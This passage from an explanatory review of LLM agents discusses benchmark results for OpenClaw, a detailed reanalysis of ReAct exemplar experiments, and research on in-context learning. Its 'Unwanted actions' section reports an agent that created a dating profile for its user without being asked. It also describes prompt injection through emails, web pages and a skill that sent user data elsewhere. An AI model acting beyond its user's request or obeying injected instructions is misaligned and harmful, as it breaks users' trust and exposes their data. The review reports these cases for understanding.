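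Agents did much worse on everyday web errands. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, gave OpenClaw 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Their software blocked the final submission, so no order went through. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks at an average cost of $7.51 each. GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%, and 68 of the tasks were not completed by any model.

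Some of the old problems reappeared. Sonnet's failed runs took a median of 120 tool calls, compared with 64 for its successful ones. In many failed runs, the agent kept retrying a page that blocked automated visitors or kept rereading the same page. GPT-5.4 often gave up early, after an average of 13 calls. In many runs, the agent also reached the last step but never pressed the button to submit or pay. Zhang and colleagues count this as failure because the user had asked for the whole task, but some users would rather have an agent stop there and ask. The scores also include failures caused by websites' defences against bots, which a better model might not overcome.

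OpenClaw's success also depends on whether someone has already written instructions for the job. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tested it on tasks on Apple computers. Where a ready-made skill covered the task, OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for a baseline scaffold using the same model. Without a matching skill, the advantage largely disappeared, and five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with the baseline. Like an exemplar, a skill supplies knowledge about a task in advance, so a demonstration on a task with a good skill reveals little about performance on other tasks.

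### Unwanted actions

An agent with access to someone's email, files and accounts can do more damage than one that only writes reports. In February 2026, news outlets reported that Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do and to join websites for agents. He later discovered that the agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches, though he had not explicitly asked it to. The model had again filled in the details of a broad goal, but this time the result was public.

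Other people can also exploit the loop by putting instructions in an email or web page. Everything the agent reads goes into its prompt, so the model can mistake these instructions for the user's. This attack is called prompt injection. Skills carry the same risk. Researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill and found that it sent the user's data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. These individual cases, like the early reports on AutoGPT, don't show how often such things happen. In March 2026, the Chinese authorities considered the risk serious enough to restrict the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-run companies.

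## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

The results of AutoGPT and OpenClaw suggest that worked solutions and written skills help an agent, but the scaffolds or tasks also differed, so the effect of the examples can't be isolated. A controlled experiment changes only the examples and keeps the model, scaffold and test games fixed.

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed the examples in ReAct's prompts. The paper is the journal version of a 2024 study by the same three researchers (Verma et al.), and adds more models, tests on WebShop and a comparison without thoughts. They concluded that ReAct succeeds because its examples closely resemble the task, and that the thoughts contribute little. Their results do show that performance depends on the examples, most clearly in one model. But some of the largest drops could have simpler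 explanations, such as a command that the prompt never showed.

### The experiments

Bhambri and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 (Turbo and Instruct), two of GPT-4 (0314 and 0613), GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They reused the scaffold that Yao (2023) released as *ReAct Prompting* and switched off random sampling. On ALFWorld, the GPT-3.5 models played all 134 unseen games, while GPT-4 and Opus played only 60, ten of each task type, because of cost. The scaffold resends the whole record at every step, so 134 games took about 14 million input tokens, or roughly 100,000 per game. On WebShop, GPT-4 and Opus received 50 instructions and the other models 500.

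In one of ReAct's prompt examples, the agent has to put an apple on a side table. It searches the fridge, three dining tables, the side table, the countertop and the sink before it finds an apple in the bin. Most of the variations edit examples like this one.

| Variation | Change to the exemplars | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | Only commands and replies remain | The agent goes to the fridge without first writing where apples usually are |
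| Thoughts first | One long thought at the start replaces all the others | "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it" |
| Thoughts first, no names | The same, in general terms | "I need to find and take the object" |
| Placebo | A stock phrase replaces every thought | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" |
| Reordered | The sentences within a thought swap places | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple" |
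| Mistakes | Two impossible commands | The agent tries to put down the apple before picking it up |
| Mistakes explained | A thought follows each mistake | "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3" |
| Synonyms | New names for 36 objects and places | "Refrigerator" for "fridge" |
| Detours | A different goal location and pointless extra steps | The agent returns to five places it has already searched |
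| Shortest route | Only the necessary steps | The agent goes straight to the bin |
| All six types | Six exemplars, one per task type | A cleaning game comes with one cleaning exemplar and five others |
| One mismatched | One exemplar comes from another task type | A cleaning game comes with one cooling and one cleaning exemplar |
| Both mismatched | Both exemplars come from another task type | A heating game comes with two exemplars of simply placing an object |

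These are the success rates on ALFWorld, in percent:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts first, no names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
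| Mistakes | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistakes explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Detours | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| All six types | 32.0 | Prompt too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One mismatched | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both mismatched | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The older GPT-4-0314 gave similar results to GPT-4-0613 on most prompts and solved no games when both exemplars were mismatched. Bhambri and colleagues do not report a result for it with thoughts removed from the prompt.

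### How much could be chance

The paper prints 95% confidence intervals for these results, but they don't match the number of games. The usual formula for a success rate $p$ in $n$ games is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The paper gives a confidence interval of 36.8% to 56.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo's 46.6%, which would be right for 100 games. The percentages imply that GPT-3.5 played 134 games and that GPT-4 and Opus played 60, so the printed intervals are a little too wide for GPT-3.5 and too narrow for the other two. The next table recalculates the most important intervals with Wilson's method, which works better for rates near zero.

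| Model and prompt | Games solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Instruct, ReAct | 68 of 134 | 42–59% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct, both mismatched | 7 of 134 | 3–10% |
| GPT-4-0613, ReAct | 16 of 60 | 17–39% |
| GPT-4-0613, no thoughts | 42 of 60 | 57–80% |
| GPT-4-0613, both mismatched | 2 of 60 | 1–11% |
| Claude 3 Opus, ReAct | 34 of 60 | 44–68% |
| Claude 3 Opus, placebo | 18 of 60 | 20–43% |
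| Claude 3 Opus, both mismatched | 4 of 60 | 3–16% |

The collapse with both exemplars mismatched is too large to be chance in any of these models, but many smaller differences could be chance. Two prompts need to differ by roughly 18 percentage points with 60 games, or 12 points with 134, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even a larger difference may depend on the particular exemplars, since results varied by 23 points among ReAct's original prompts.

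The number of games behind GPT-3.5-Turbo's results is also uncertain. Its 1.6% fits one game in 60, but not any whole number out of 134. Some of its runs may have covered fewer games than stated, or the figure may be an average over task types, but it is close to zero either way.

### Where the thoughts go and what they contain

Moving all the thoughts to the start of the exemplars raised the success rate of every GPT model tested by 11 to 20 points. Opus's success rate fell by about 7 points, which may be chance. This is fairly good evidence that thoughts don't have to come between actions in ALFWorld. The game suits planning in advance because nothing in the room changes unless the agent changes it. Bhambri and colleagues note that this approach wouldn't work in an environment that changes by itself.

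The improvement may also come from a difference between the prompts printed in the paper. The thoughts-first exemplar opens with a plan for the whole task: find and take an apple, then put it on the side table. The ReAct exemplar has no such plan. It matches the older of two sets of exemplars in Yao's released code, which leaves out this opening thought for simple placing tasks. The thoughts-first exemplar resembles the newer set. If Bhambri and colleagues ran the prompts as printed, they changed how much guidance the agent got as well as where it appeared.

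The placebo results differ by model. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did no worse with "Take a deep breath" than with real thoughts, which supports the claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. The content did matter for Opus, which fell from 34 solved games to 18. Opus also solved only 18 with explained mistakes, where the thoughts again gave no guidance on what to do next.

The effect on GPT-3.5-Instruct is harder to judge, because its drop from 50.7% to 41% with placebo thoughts could still be chance. In the first version of the study, Verma and colleagues reported a ReAct score of 44.7% for this model, which made the placebo look almost harmless. In the journal version, the ReAct score is eight games higher, but the results for the variations are unchanged. They still write that mistakes in the examples improved the GPT models' performance, although GPT-3.5-Instruct now does slightly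 worse with them than with ordinary ReAct.

The good results from exemplars with mistakes may also be due partly to the absence of thoughts. A diagram in the paper shows these exemplars with their usual thoughts, but the full prompt in the appendix is the no-thoughts prompt with two impossible commands added. Bhambri and colleagues observed that the models wrote no thoughts when the exemplars had none, so the agents in this test probably wrote only actions. GPT-4-0613 seems to have done better without thoughts, since it solved 60% of games with this prompt and 70% with the plain no-thoughts prompt, compared with 27% with ReAct.

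That 70% is the most direct challenge to ReAct's central claim, since in the original experiments thoughts helped with every prompt. One possible cause is that thoughts use up the agent's limited number of steps. Yao's scaffold stops after 49 steps and counts each thought as one. Another is that a mistaken thought stays in the record. In a published run, a ReAct agent that had to put a pencil on a shelf found the pencil, but then wrote that shelf 1 was empty, so it needed another shelf. After several more thoughts, it gave up on the shelves and tried a desk. An agent that writes no thoughts can't mislead itself in this way, though it can still repeat a useless command.

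### Synonyms, detours and shorter solutions

When the exemplars used synonyms for the game's words, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6% and GPT-4-0613's fell from 26.7% to 10%. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus barely changed. A person who had read an exemplar about a "refrigerator" would have no trouble with a game that called it a "fridge". Bhambri and colleagues take the results as a sign of severe brittleness.

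The printed prompt contains an error that may explain much of the drop. A search-and-replace appears to have changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" even inside other words, turning the command "open" into "oballpointpen". The replacement of "pot" likewise turned "potato" into "saucepanato". The exemplar shows the agent typing "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and the game's reply describes the refrigerator as "oballpointpen". An agent that copied this command could never open a cupboard or a drawer. If the experiment used this prompt, it tested both whether a model understands synonyms and whether it copies a nonsense command. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus may have done well because they wrote "open" anyway.

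Detours had little effect. Opus had the biggest drop, 10 percentage points, or six games out of 60. Bhambri and colleagues describe Opus as severely affected by both synonyms and detours, but its results could be due to chance.

Shortening the exemplars to the necessary steps had a larger effect. In a shortened exemplar, the agent goes straight to the right bin and never has to search. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus did 11 and 13 points worse with these exemplars, but GPT-4-0613 doubled its success rate to 53.3%, and the older GPT-4 rose from 23.3% to 50%. The two GPT-4 models apparently did not need an example of a search to carry one out.

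### Exemplars from another task type

In their central experiment, Bhambri and colleagues replaced both exemplars with ones from another task type. They chose one substitute for each type, so cleaning games came with cooling exemplars, for example, and cooling games with exemplars of placing two objects. Success fell from 50.7% to 5.2% with GPT-3.5-Instruct, from 26.7% to 3.3% with GPT-4-0613 and from 56.6% to 6.6% with Opus. It also fell when the prompt put the thoughts first, from 46.6% to 10.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

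When only one of the two exemplars was mismatched, most models performed about as well as usual. GPT-3.5-Turbo, both versions of GPT-4 and Opus stayed within seven points of their normal ReAct scores. Bhambri and colleagues write that performance dropped significantly, but that is true only of GPT-3.5-Instruct, which solved 24 games instead of 68.

Irrelevant exemplars also did little harm as long as the prompt included a relevant one. With six exemplars, one for each task type, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32%, GPT-4-0613 23.3% and Opus 50%, all close to their usual results. Bhambri and colleagues put the matching exemplar last, which had worked best in a trial with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Someone with a known list of chores could therefore write one exemplar for each and use them all together, instead of choosing a new pair for every task. However, the prompt would grow with the list, and six exemplars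 were already too many for GPT-3.5-Instruct.

### Commands missing from the prompt

ALFWorld accepts only certain commands. To heat an egg, for instance, the agent has to type "heat egg 2 with microwave 1". The game can list all the valid commands at each step, as Shridhar and colleagues explain in the documentation, but ReAct's ALFWorld prompt omits this list. The prompt opens with a sentence about interacting with a household, followed immediately by the exemplars. (ReAct's prompt for Wikipedia questions, by contrast, lists and explains the three allowed actions.) The exemplars are therefore the agent's only source for the wording of the commands, and mismatched exemplars often lack a command that the task requires.

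| Test task | Exemplars used instead | Necessary command that they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | Possibly "put" |
| Clean | Cool | "clean" |
| Heat | Put | "heat" |
| Cool | PutTwo | "cool" |
| Examine | Clean | "use", for the lamp |
| PutTwo | Heat | None |

The entry for Put is uncertain because Yao's two sets of exemplars differ. The older Examine exemplars end with a "put" command, oddly followed by a message that the lamp has turned on. At least one of the newer ones has no "put" command.

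Bhambri and colleagues argue that the agent should cope with mismatched examples because the task types share up to 80% of their actions. But the remaining actions include the one that defines the task, and an agent that finds the egg still fails if it can't heat it. An agent that uses only commands it has seen could solve at most the 24 Put games and 17 PutTwo games, or 31% of the 134. If it can't solve the Put games either, the limit falls to 13%. An agent that normally solves half its games would probably score well below either limit, so missing commands could explain most of the drop to 5.2%.

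Some of the missing commands are easy to guess, such as "clean pan 1 with sinkbasin 1" when an exemplar contains "cool pan 1 with fridge 1". A heating game with Put exemplars is much harder, because nothing in the prompt suggests that "heat" is a command. A person might reasonably put an egg in the microwave and look for a way to switch it on. In Yang and colleagues' tests of AutoGPT, weaker models also had trouble working out how to heat a mug.

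The pencil game may be an example of this problem. With mismatched exemplars, the agent found the pencil but wrote that it had found no place to put it on shelves 1 and 2. It ended by noting that no members of the household were available to help. An agent that didn't know the command for putting something down might behave this way, but the ReAct agent with matching exemplars also failed this game, so this single record is weak evidence of the problem.

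Missing commands can't explain all of the lost successes. When GPT-3.5-Instruct was given one matching and one mismatched exemplar, the prompt contained every command the task needed, but its successes still fell by nearly two-thirds. This is the study's strongest evidence that performance depends on the exemplars, although it comes from one model and one arbitrary choice of substitute exemplars.

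The difference matters because the two causes need different fixes. If the agent only lacks the wording of a command, one sentence in the prompt will fix the problem for every task of that type. If it can't adapt a plan from one task to another, someone has to write a new example. A test that put both mismatched examples and a list of commands in the prompt would separate the two causes, but Bhambri and colleagues did not include one.

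A missing command might also explain why GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct failed every cleaning and examining task, since each kind requires a command that simple placing tasks don't.

### From one object to two

Bhambri and colleagues also describe two tests in which the exemplars should have contained every necessary command. When GPT-3.5-Instruct received exemplars of placing one object but had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it received exemplars of heating food and then placing it somewhere, but only had to place a single object, its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. If these figures are correct, they are strong evidence, because the first task only repeats a routine from the exemplars and the second only leaves out a step.

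However, the figures don't fit the number of games of each type. ALFWorld has 17 unseen PutTwo games, so 9% is impossible, since one success would be 6% and two would be 12%. The figures do fit the 23 heating games, where 12 successes would be 52% and 2 would be 9%. Similarly, 18% is impossible with 24 Put games but matches 3 successes in the 17 PutTwo games.

These two pairings also occur in the main experiment, where heating games came with Put exemplars and PutTwo games with heating exemplars. The results may therefore be mislabeled results from that experiment. The starting scores also suggest this, since it would be strange for an agent to solve 52% of the two-object tasks but only 18% of the one-object tasks. When Jovan Cvijanović (2025) repeated the ReAct experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the agent solved 71% of the one-object tasks and 30% of the two-object tasks.

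If the labels are wrong, the results are much weaker. The drop from 52% to 9% would come from an agent that had to heat objects without having seen the heating command, and the drop from 18% to 0% would amount to three games. Bhambri and colleagues also mention poor performance on two-object tasks in their first trials, so the effect may well be real even if these numbers don't measure it.

### Answers the game couldn't read

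GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt. Llama repeated invalid commands until it ran out of steps. GPT-4o often explained why an earlier command had failed, or put a justification before the next one. Yao's scaffold takes a single line from the model, treats it as a thought only if it begins with "think:", and otherwise sends it to the game, so a sensible command fails if a few words of explanation come before it.

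Bhambri and colleagues decided not to write a program to extract the command from GPT-4o's output, because the other models had no such help. This treated the models consistently, but it means that GPT-4o's zero reflects its output format rather than its ability to plan. In *SGG-ReflAct*, the same model with ReAct solved about 80% of the games.

The Claude models also scored zero at first. Opus began solving tasks after Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time with no extra information. The instruction gives "pick up apple" as a correct answer, although the game's command is "take", followed by the object and its location. Opus solved tasks despite this mismatch, but Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, still solved none. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to an average of 1% over six runs. Since only the Claude models had this instruction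 in the main experiments, comparisons between Claude and GPT are less reliable than comparisons between prompts for the same model.

Invalid commands were common even among models that scored above zero. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct gave an invalid command 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80% of the time. Bhambri and colleagues interpret this as a failure to put thoughts into action. Some of these errors may just reflect difficulty with the game's strict wording, which a list of valid commands might reduce.

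### Why the WebShop scores were so low

ReAct bought the right product for 40% of instructions in the original WebShop experiment. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, no model exceeded 9% with any prompt.

| Model | Instructions | ReAct | No thoughts | Thoughts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 500 | 1.04% | 1.12% | 2.20% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 500 | 7.16% | 7.24% | 7.52% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 50 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
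| GPT-4o | 500 | 2.24% | 4.64% | 4.68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 3.16% | 1.44% | 3.28% |

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that exemplar dependence is to blame. They didn't have the exact instructions from the original experiment, so they drew new ones at random, and they think this may have removed a similarity between the exemplar and the test instructions. That explanation is hard to believe because ReAct's only WebShop exemplar shows someone buying deodorant, which has little in common with most of the products in either test.

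Differences between the models don't explain these low scores well either. Yao reports 35.8% for GPT-3, an older model, and Kim and colleagues' ReAct scores with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also far higher.

A fault in the simulated store seems more likely. The instructions in *React Brittleness*, the code released with the study, describe a script that switches the store to a larger set of products, which the user has to run separately for each copy of the store. If someone forgot this step, many of the requested products might not have been on sale, and every agent would have done badly whatever its prompt. There is no proof that this happened, but it would fit the uniformly low scores.

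The results are weak evidence about the effect of thoughts or exemplars. GPT-4-0613's apparent improvement from 4% to 8% without thoughts is a difference of two purchases. The paper also reports a second set of GPT-4o results on 500 instructions, with 4% for ReAct and 8% without thoughts. Both figures are almost twice those in the main table, so the scores varied considerably even for the same model and prompt.

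### Repetitions of ReAct

When Cvijanović repeated Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, the result for GPT-3.5-Turbo was the opposite. Averaged over the six ALFWorld task types, the agent solved 59% of games with thoughts and 43% without. Bhambri and colleagues had measured 27.6% with thoughts and 34.3% without.

| ALFWorld task type | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Put | 71% | 45% |
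| Clean | 60% | 40% |
| Heat | 82% | 50% |
| Cool | 75% | 54% |
| Examine | 38% | 48% |
| PutTwo | 30% | 21% |

Cvijanović's two-page report was written for a summer school application and doesn't specify the exact prompts or the number of runs. It says ReAct beat the other methods on every benchmark, but its own table shows chain-of-thought prompting ahead on HotpotQA, by 36.4% to 29.4%. The report is therefore weak evidence that thoughts help, but it does show that a model with the same name can score twice as high in another researcher's set-up. The two set-ups may have used different versions of the model or the prompt. They may also have used different versions of the game, since Bhambri and colleagues' installation instructions don't specify a version of ALFWorld.

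Other results on ALFWorld also tend to be higher than those of Bhambri and colleagues, including the results for Yao's GPT-3 agent and for AutoGPT with GPT-4. Thoughts made almost no difference to GPT-4o in *SGG-ReflAct*, but they lowered GPT-4-0613's score by 43 points in Bhambri and colleagues' tests. How much thoughts help evidently depends on the model and the scaffold. These results don't contradict the collapse with mismatched exemplars, because none of them comes from a test with exemplars of the wrong task type.

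## How language models use the examples they are shown

Bhambri and colleagues' ALFWorld tests suggest that an exemplar's resemblance to the task can matter more than the reasoning written in it. Experiments on simpler tasks had produced a similar result in 2022. Those earlier experiments help explain why prompted agents follow their exemplars so closely, and why doing so can also be useful.

### What exemplars teach

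Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct answers. They used six language models, the largest being GPT-3, and 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Prompts normally contained 16 examples. In one version, the researchers replaced each example's answer with a random one from the same options, so a positive review might be labelled "negative".

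This lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Exemplars with only wrong answers still gave higher scores than no exemplars. In two models the researchers examined more closely, wrong answers preserved 92% to 100% of the exemplars' benefit in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10 points.

Other changes to the exemplars lowered scores more. Scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points when the exemplars contained sentences from an unrelated source. They fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the answer options and the model had to produce the answer itself. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars mainly show what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, rather than teaching the models to tell a good review from a bad one, which they could already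 do.

An agent's closest equivalent to the answer options is the set of commands its environment accepts. In the ALFWorld tests, the mismatched exemplars often left out a command that the task required.

Larger models do use the answers in their examples, at least when these follow a consistent pattern. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the examples had reversed labels but the scoring used the correct ones, so a model that picked up the reversed rule would score below chance. Small models lost little accuracy because they kept to what they had learned in training. The largest models fell well below 50%, although GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Min and colleagues' tests with only wrong answers used models of up to 6 billion weights, which may have been too small to show this effect. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small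 models still fail to pick up a reversed rule.

The order and wording of examples also matter. ReAct's success rate on ALFWorld varied widely with the selection and order of its examples. Min and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 that found few-shot prompting brittle and oversensitive.

### Induction heads

The way language models copy from their prompts may be part of the explanation. Most are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, the text so far might be "take mug open drawer take", with each word as one token.

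| Position | Token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | – |
| 2 | mug | take |
| 3 | open | mug |
| 4 | drawer | open |
| 5 | take | drawer |

The first head copies the information in the right-hand column into each position. The second, called the induction head, compares the current token, "take", with that column. It finds a match at position 2 and makes the token there, "mug", more likely to come next. In general,

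$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B].$$

The rule works for any $A$ and $B$, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also have a looser version, in which the earlier tokens only need to resemble the current ones. This would fit the knife game, where the model repeated a sentence from its exemplar but replaced "lettuce" with "knife".

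Olsson and colleagues drew their evidence from 34 transformers that they followed through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the network design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a task from exemplars.

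Later work supports a large role for induction heads in small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A 3-billion-weight model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had other ways to use the pattern. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how the heads form in a simplified transformer. The training time needed grows with the square of the input length.

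This kind of copying could also have kept the action-only agent looping in the knife game, since every round added another match to the record. Yao and colleagues didn't examine PaLM's attention heads, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### The agent's record as a source of exemplars

An agent's record contains examples of how it has behaved so far, even if the prompt contains none. The developers of Manus, a commercial agent whose tasks take about 50 tool calls on average, found that when it reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, it often repeated similar actions because its record was full of such actions (Ji, 2025, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). This could lead it to overgeneralise or invent things. For instance, if it had handled fifteen applicants in the same three steps, it might do the same for a sixteenth whose application needed an extra check.

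The developers addressed the problem by having their scaffold slightly vary the wording, order and layout of actions and results in the record. Ji reports that this helps but gives no success rates, so it is hard to know how large the problem or the improvement was.

Ji also recommends leaving failed actions in the record, because a model that can see an error is less likely to repeat it. This didn't work for the ALFWorld agents that kept repeating a command after the reply "Nothing happens". Both observations may be right, because software error messages usually explain more than that reply and Manus used much newer models.

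### Stored memories

Some scaffolds save finished tasks and put the most similar ones in the prompt when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples, and the researchers varied which new runs the scaffold stored.

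| New runs stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents got worse when they stored every run, because they copied their own mistakes. Storing only good runs more than doubled the success rate on health records but had only a small effect on network attacks.

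Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a tendency they call "experience following." The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A further test with the driving agent showed more convincingly that the stored answers influenced the new ones. The researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones, and performance immediately improved.

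Some stored runs looked similar to the current task but rarely led to good results. When the scaffold checked results against correct answers and deleted runs with a poor history, the success rate rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, the same method lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. A deployed agent usually has no correct answers to check against, so it would need a person or another reliable test to get the larger gains.

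### Successful runs as exemplars

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used the tendency to copy to improve an agent. Their ReAct-style agent, also based on GPT-4o-mini, started with a few human-written solutions (18 for ALFWorld). It then practised on training tasks, and the scaffold saved every successful run. Before each decision, the scaffold retrieved the most relevant parts of earlier runs, so the examples could change during a game.

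They tested the agent on ALFWorld, on InterCode-SQL, which requires database queries, and on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements to make new ones.

| Exemplars available | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Successful runs added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best collections and runs selected | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Human-written only, best of three attempts | 92% | 80% | 64% |

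Saved runs therefore helped about as much as allowing two or three attempts per task. On ALFWorld, the agent with saved runs scored 89%, slightly more than the 88% that the stronger GPT-4o scored with only human-written exemplars. The agent needed about 3,500 training games to reach 89%, but 100 games were enough for 84%.

Not every successful run was a good exemplar. An agent can make a poor decision and still finish the task, and a later agent may copy the poor decision. Early runs also influenced later ones, so five collections built in the same way ended up with different success rates. Sarukkai and colleagues dealt with this by growing five collections in parallel and periodically replacing the worst with a copy of the best. They also scored each run $\tau$ as

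$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the number of times the scaffold retrieved the run during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved that task and 0 if it didn't. A run retrieved eight times in a solved task and twice in a failed one would score 0.8. This score could favour runs that happened to accompany easy tasks. But collections of the highest-scoring runs did better than collections of the lowest-scoring ones on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, so it did contain useful information.

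These results fit with the failures caused by mismatched exemplars, because in both cases the agent did well when the prompt contained a solution to a similar task. As usual with ALFWorld, the test games involved no new kinds of chore. But the experiment shows that people don't have to write all the solutions, as long as the agent can practise and something can reliably check whether it succeeded.

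### Exemplars in newer models

By 2025, exemplars had become much less important for school and competition maths, one of the areas where chain-of-thought prompting first proved useful. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models on two sets of maths problems and found that prompts without exemplars did best once they corrected an error in the scoring. Before the correction, exemplars had seemed to help because they taught the models a layout that the scoring program could read. The program took the last number in each answer, although the instructions told the models to put the result in a box.

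They then tried several ways of choosing eight exemplars for each problem. The stronger models still did no better, and sometimes worse, than with instructions alone. Replacing half of the exemplars' text with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that these models made little use of the content. Longer solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 helped more than ordinary exemplars but rarely worked better than no exemplars. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, did reason better with exemplars.

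These were not tests of agents, and recent models have probably seen many similar maths problems in training. Exemplars remain useful where the task depends on a convention that the model can't infer. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% without exemplars to 91.3% with 30. A model may understand a review but not know where one level ends and the next begins. For complex tasks, however, *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against giving the same model exemplars because they can reduce its performance.

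Developers' guidance reflects this mixed evidence. Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's 2025 advice for reasoning models: "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also advised against adding "think step by step", because these models already do so. Starting without examples was an older idea, and a general OpenAI help page recommends the same order, with fine-tuning as the last resort.

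Anthropic has changed its emphasis more clearly. In 2024, it recommended three to five examples and suggested that more would improve performance. By 2025, it still considered examples of reasoning useful but thought that its models might do better if left to reason in their own way. In another guide, it warned that Claude 4 models follow examples closely, so these should match the desired behaviour. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. It recommends examples mainly for controlling format, tone and structure, and advises varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns, as happened with Manus's CVs.

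OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers ready-made instructions, such as when to stop and how to write code, but no worked solutions. However, OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* still recommends concrete examples of tool calls for coding with the earlier GPT-5.5, to make the agent more reliable. Neither guide gives measurements, so they are better evidence of what developers have found useful than of how much examples help.

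### What training has replaced

ReAct's exemplars showed the model how to word commands and when to write thoughts. Commercial agents now get much of this from training and the scaffold. The prompt describes the available tools, and the model has learned to request them in a fixed format. Ji explains that a scaffold can also control which tokens the model can produce, to force it to call a tool or restrict it to certain tools. Anthropic also offers a way to make answers follow a specified layout. With such controls, GPT-4o would probably not have scored zero in Bhambri and colleagues' ALFWorld tests.

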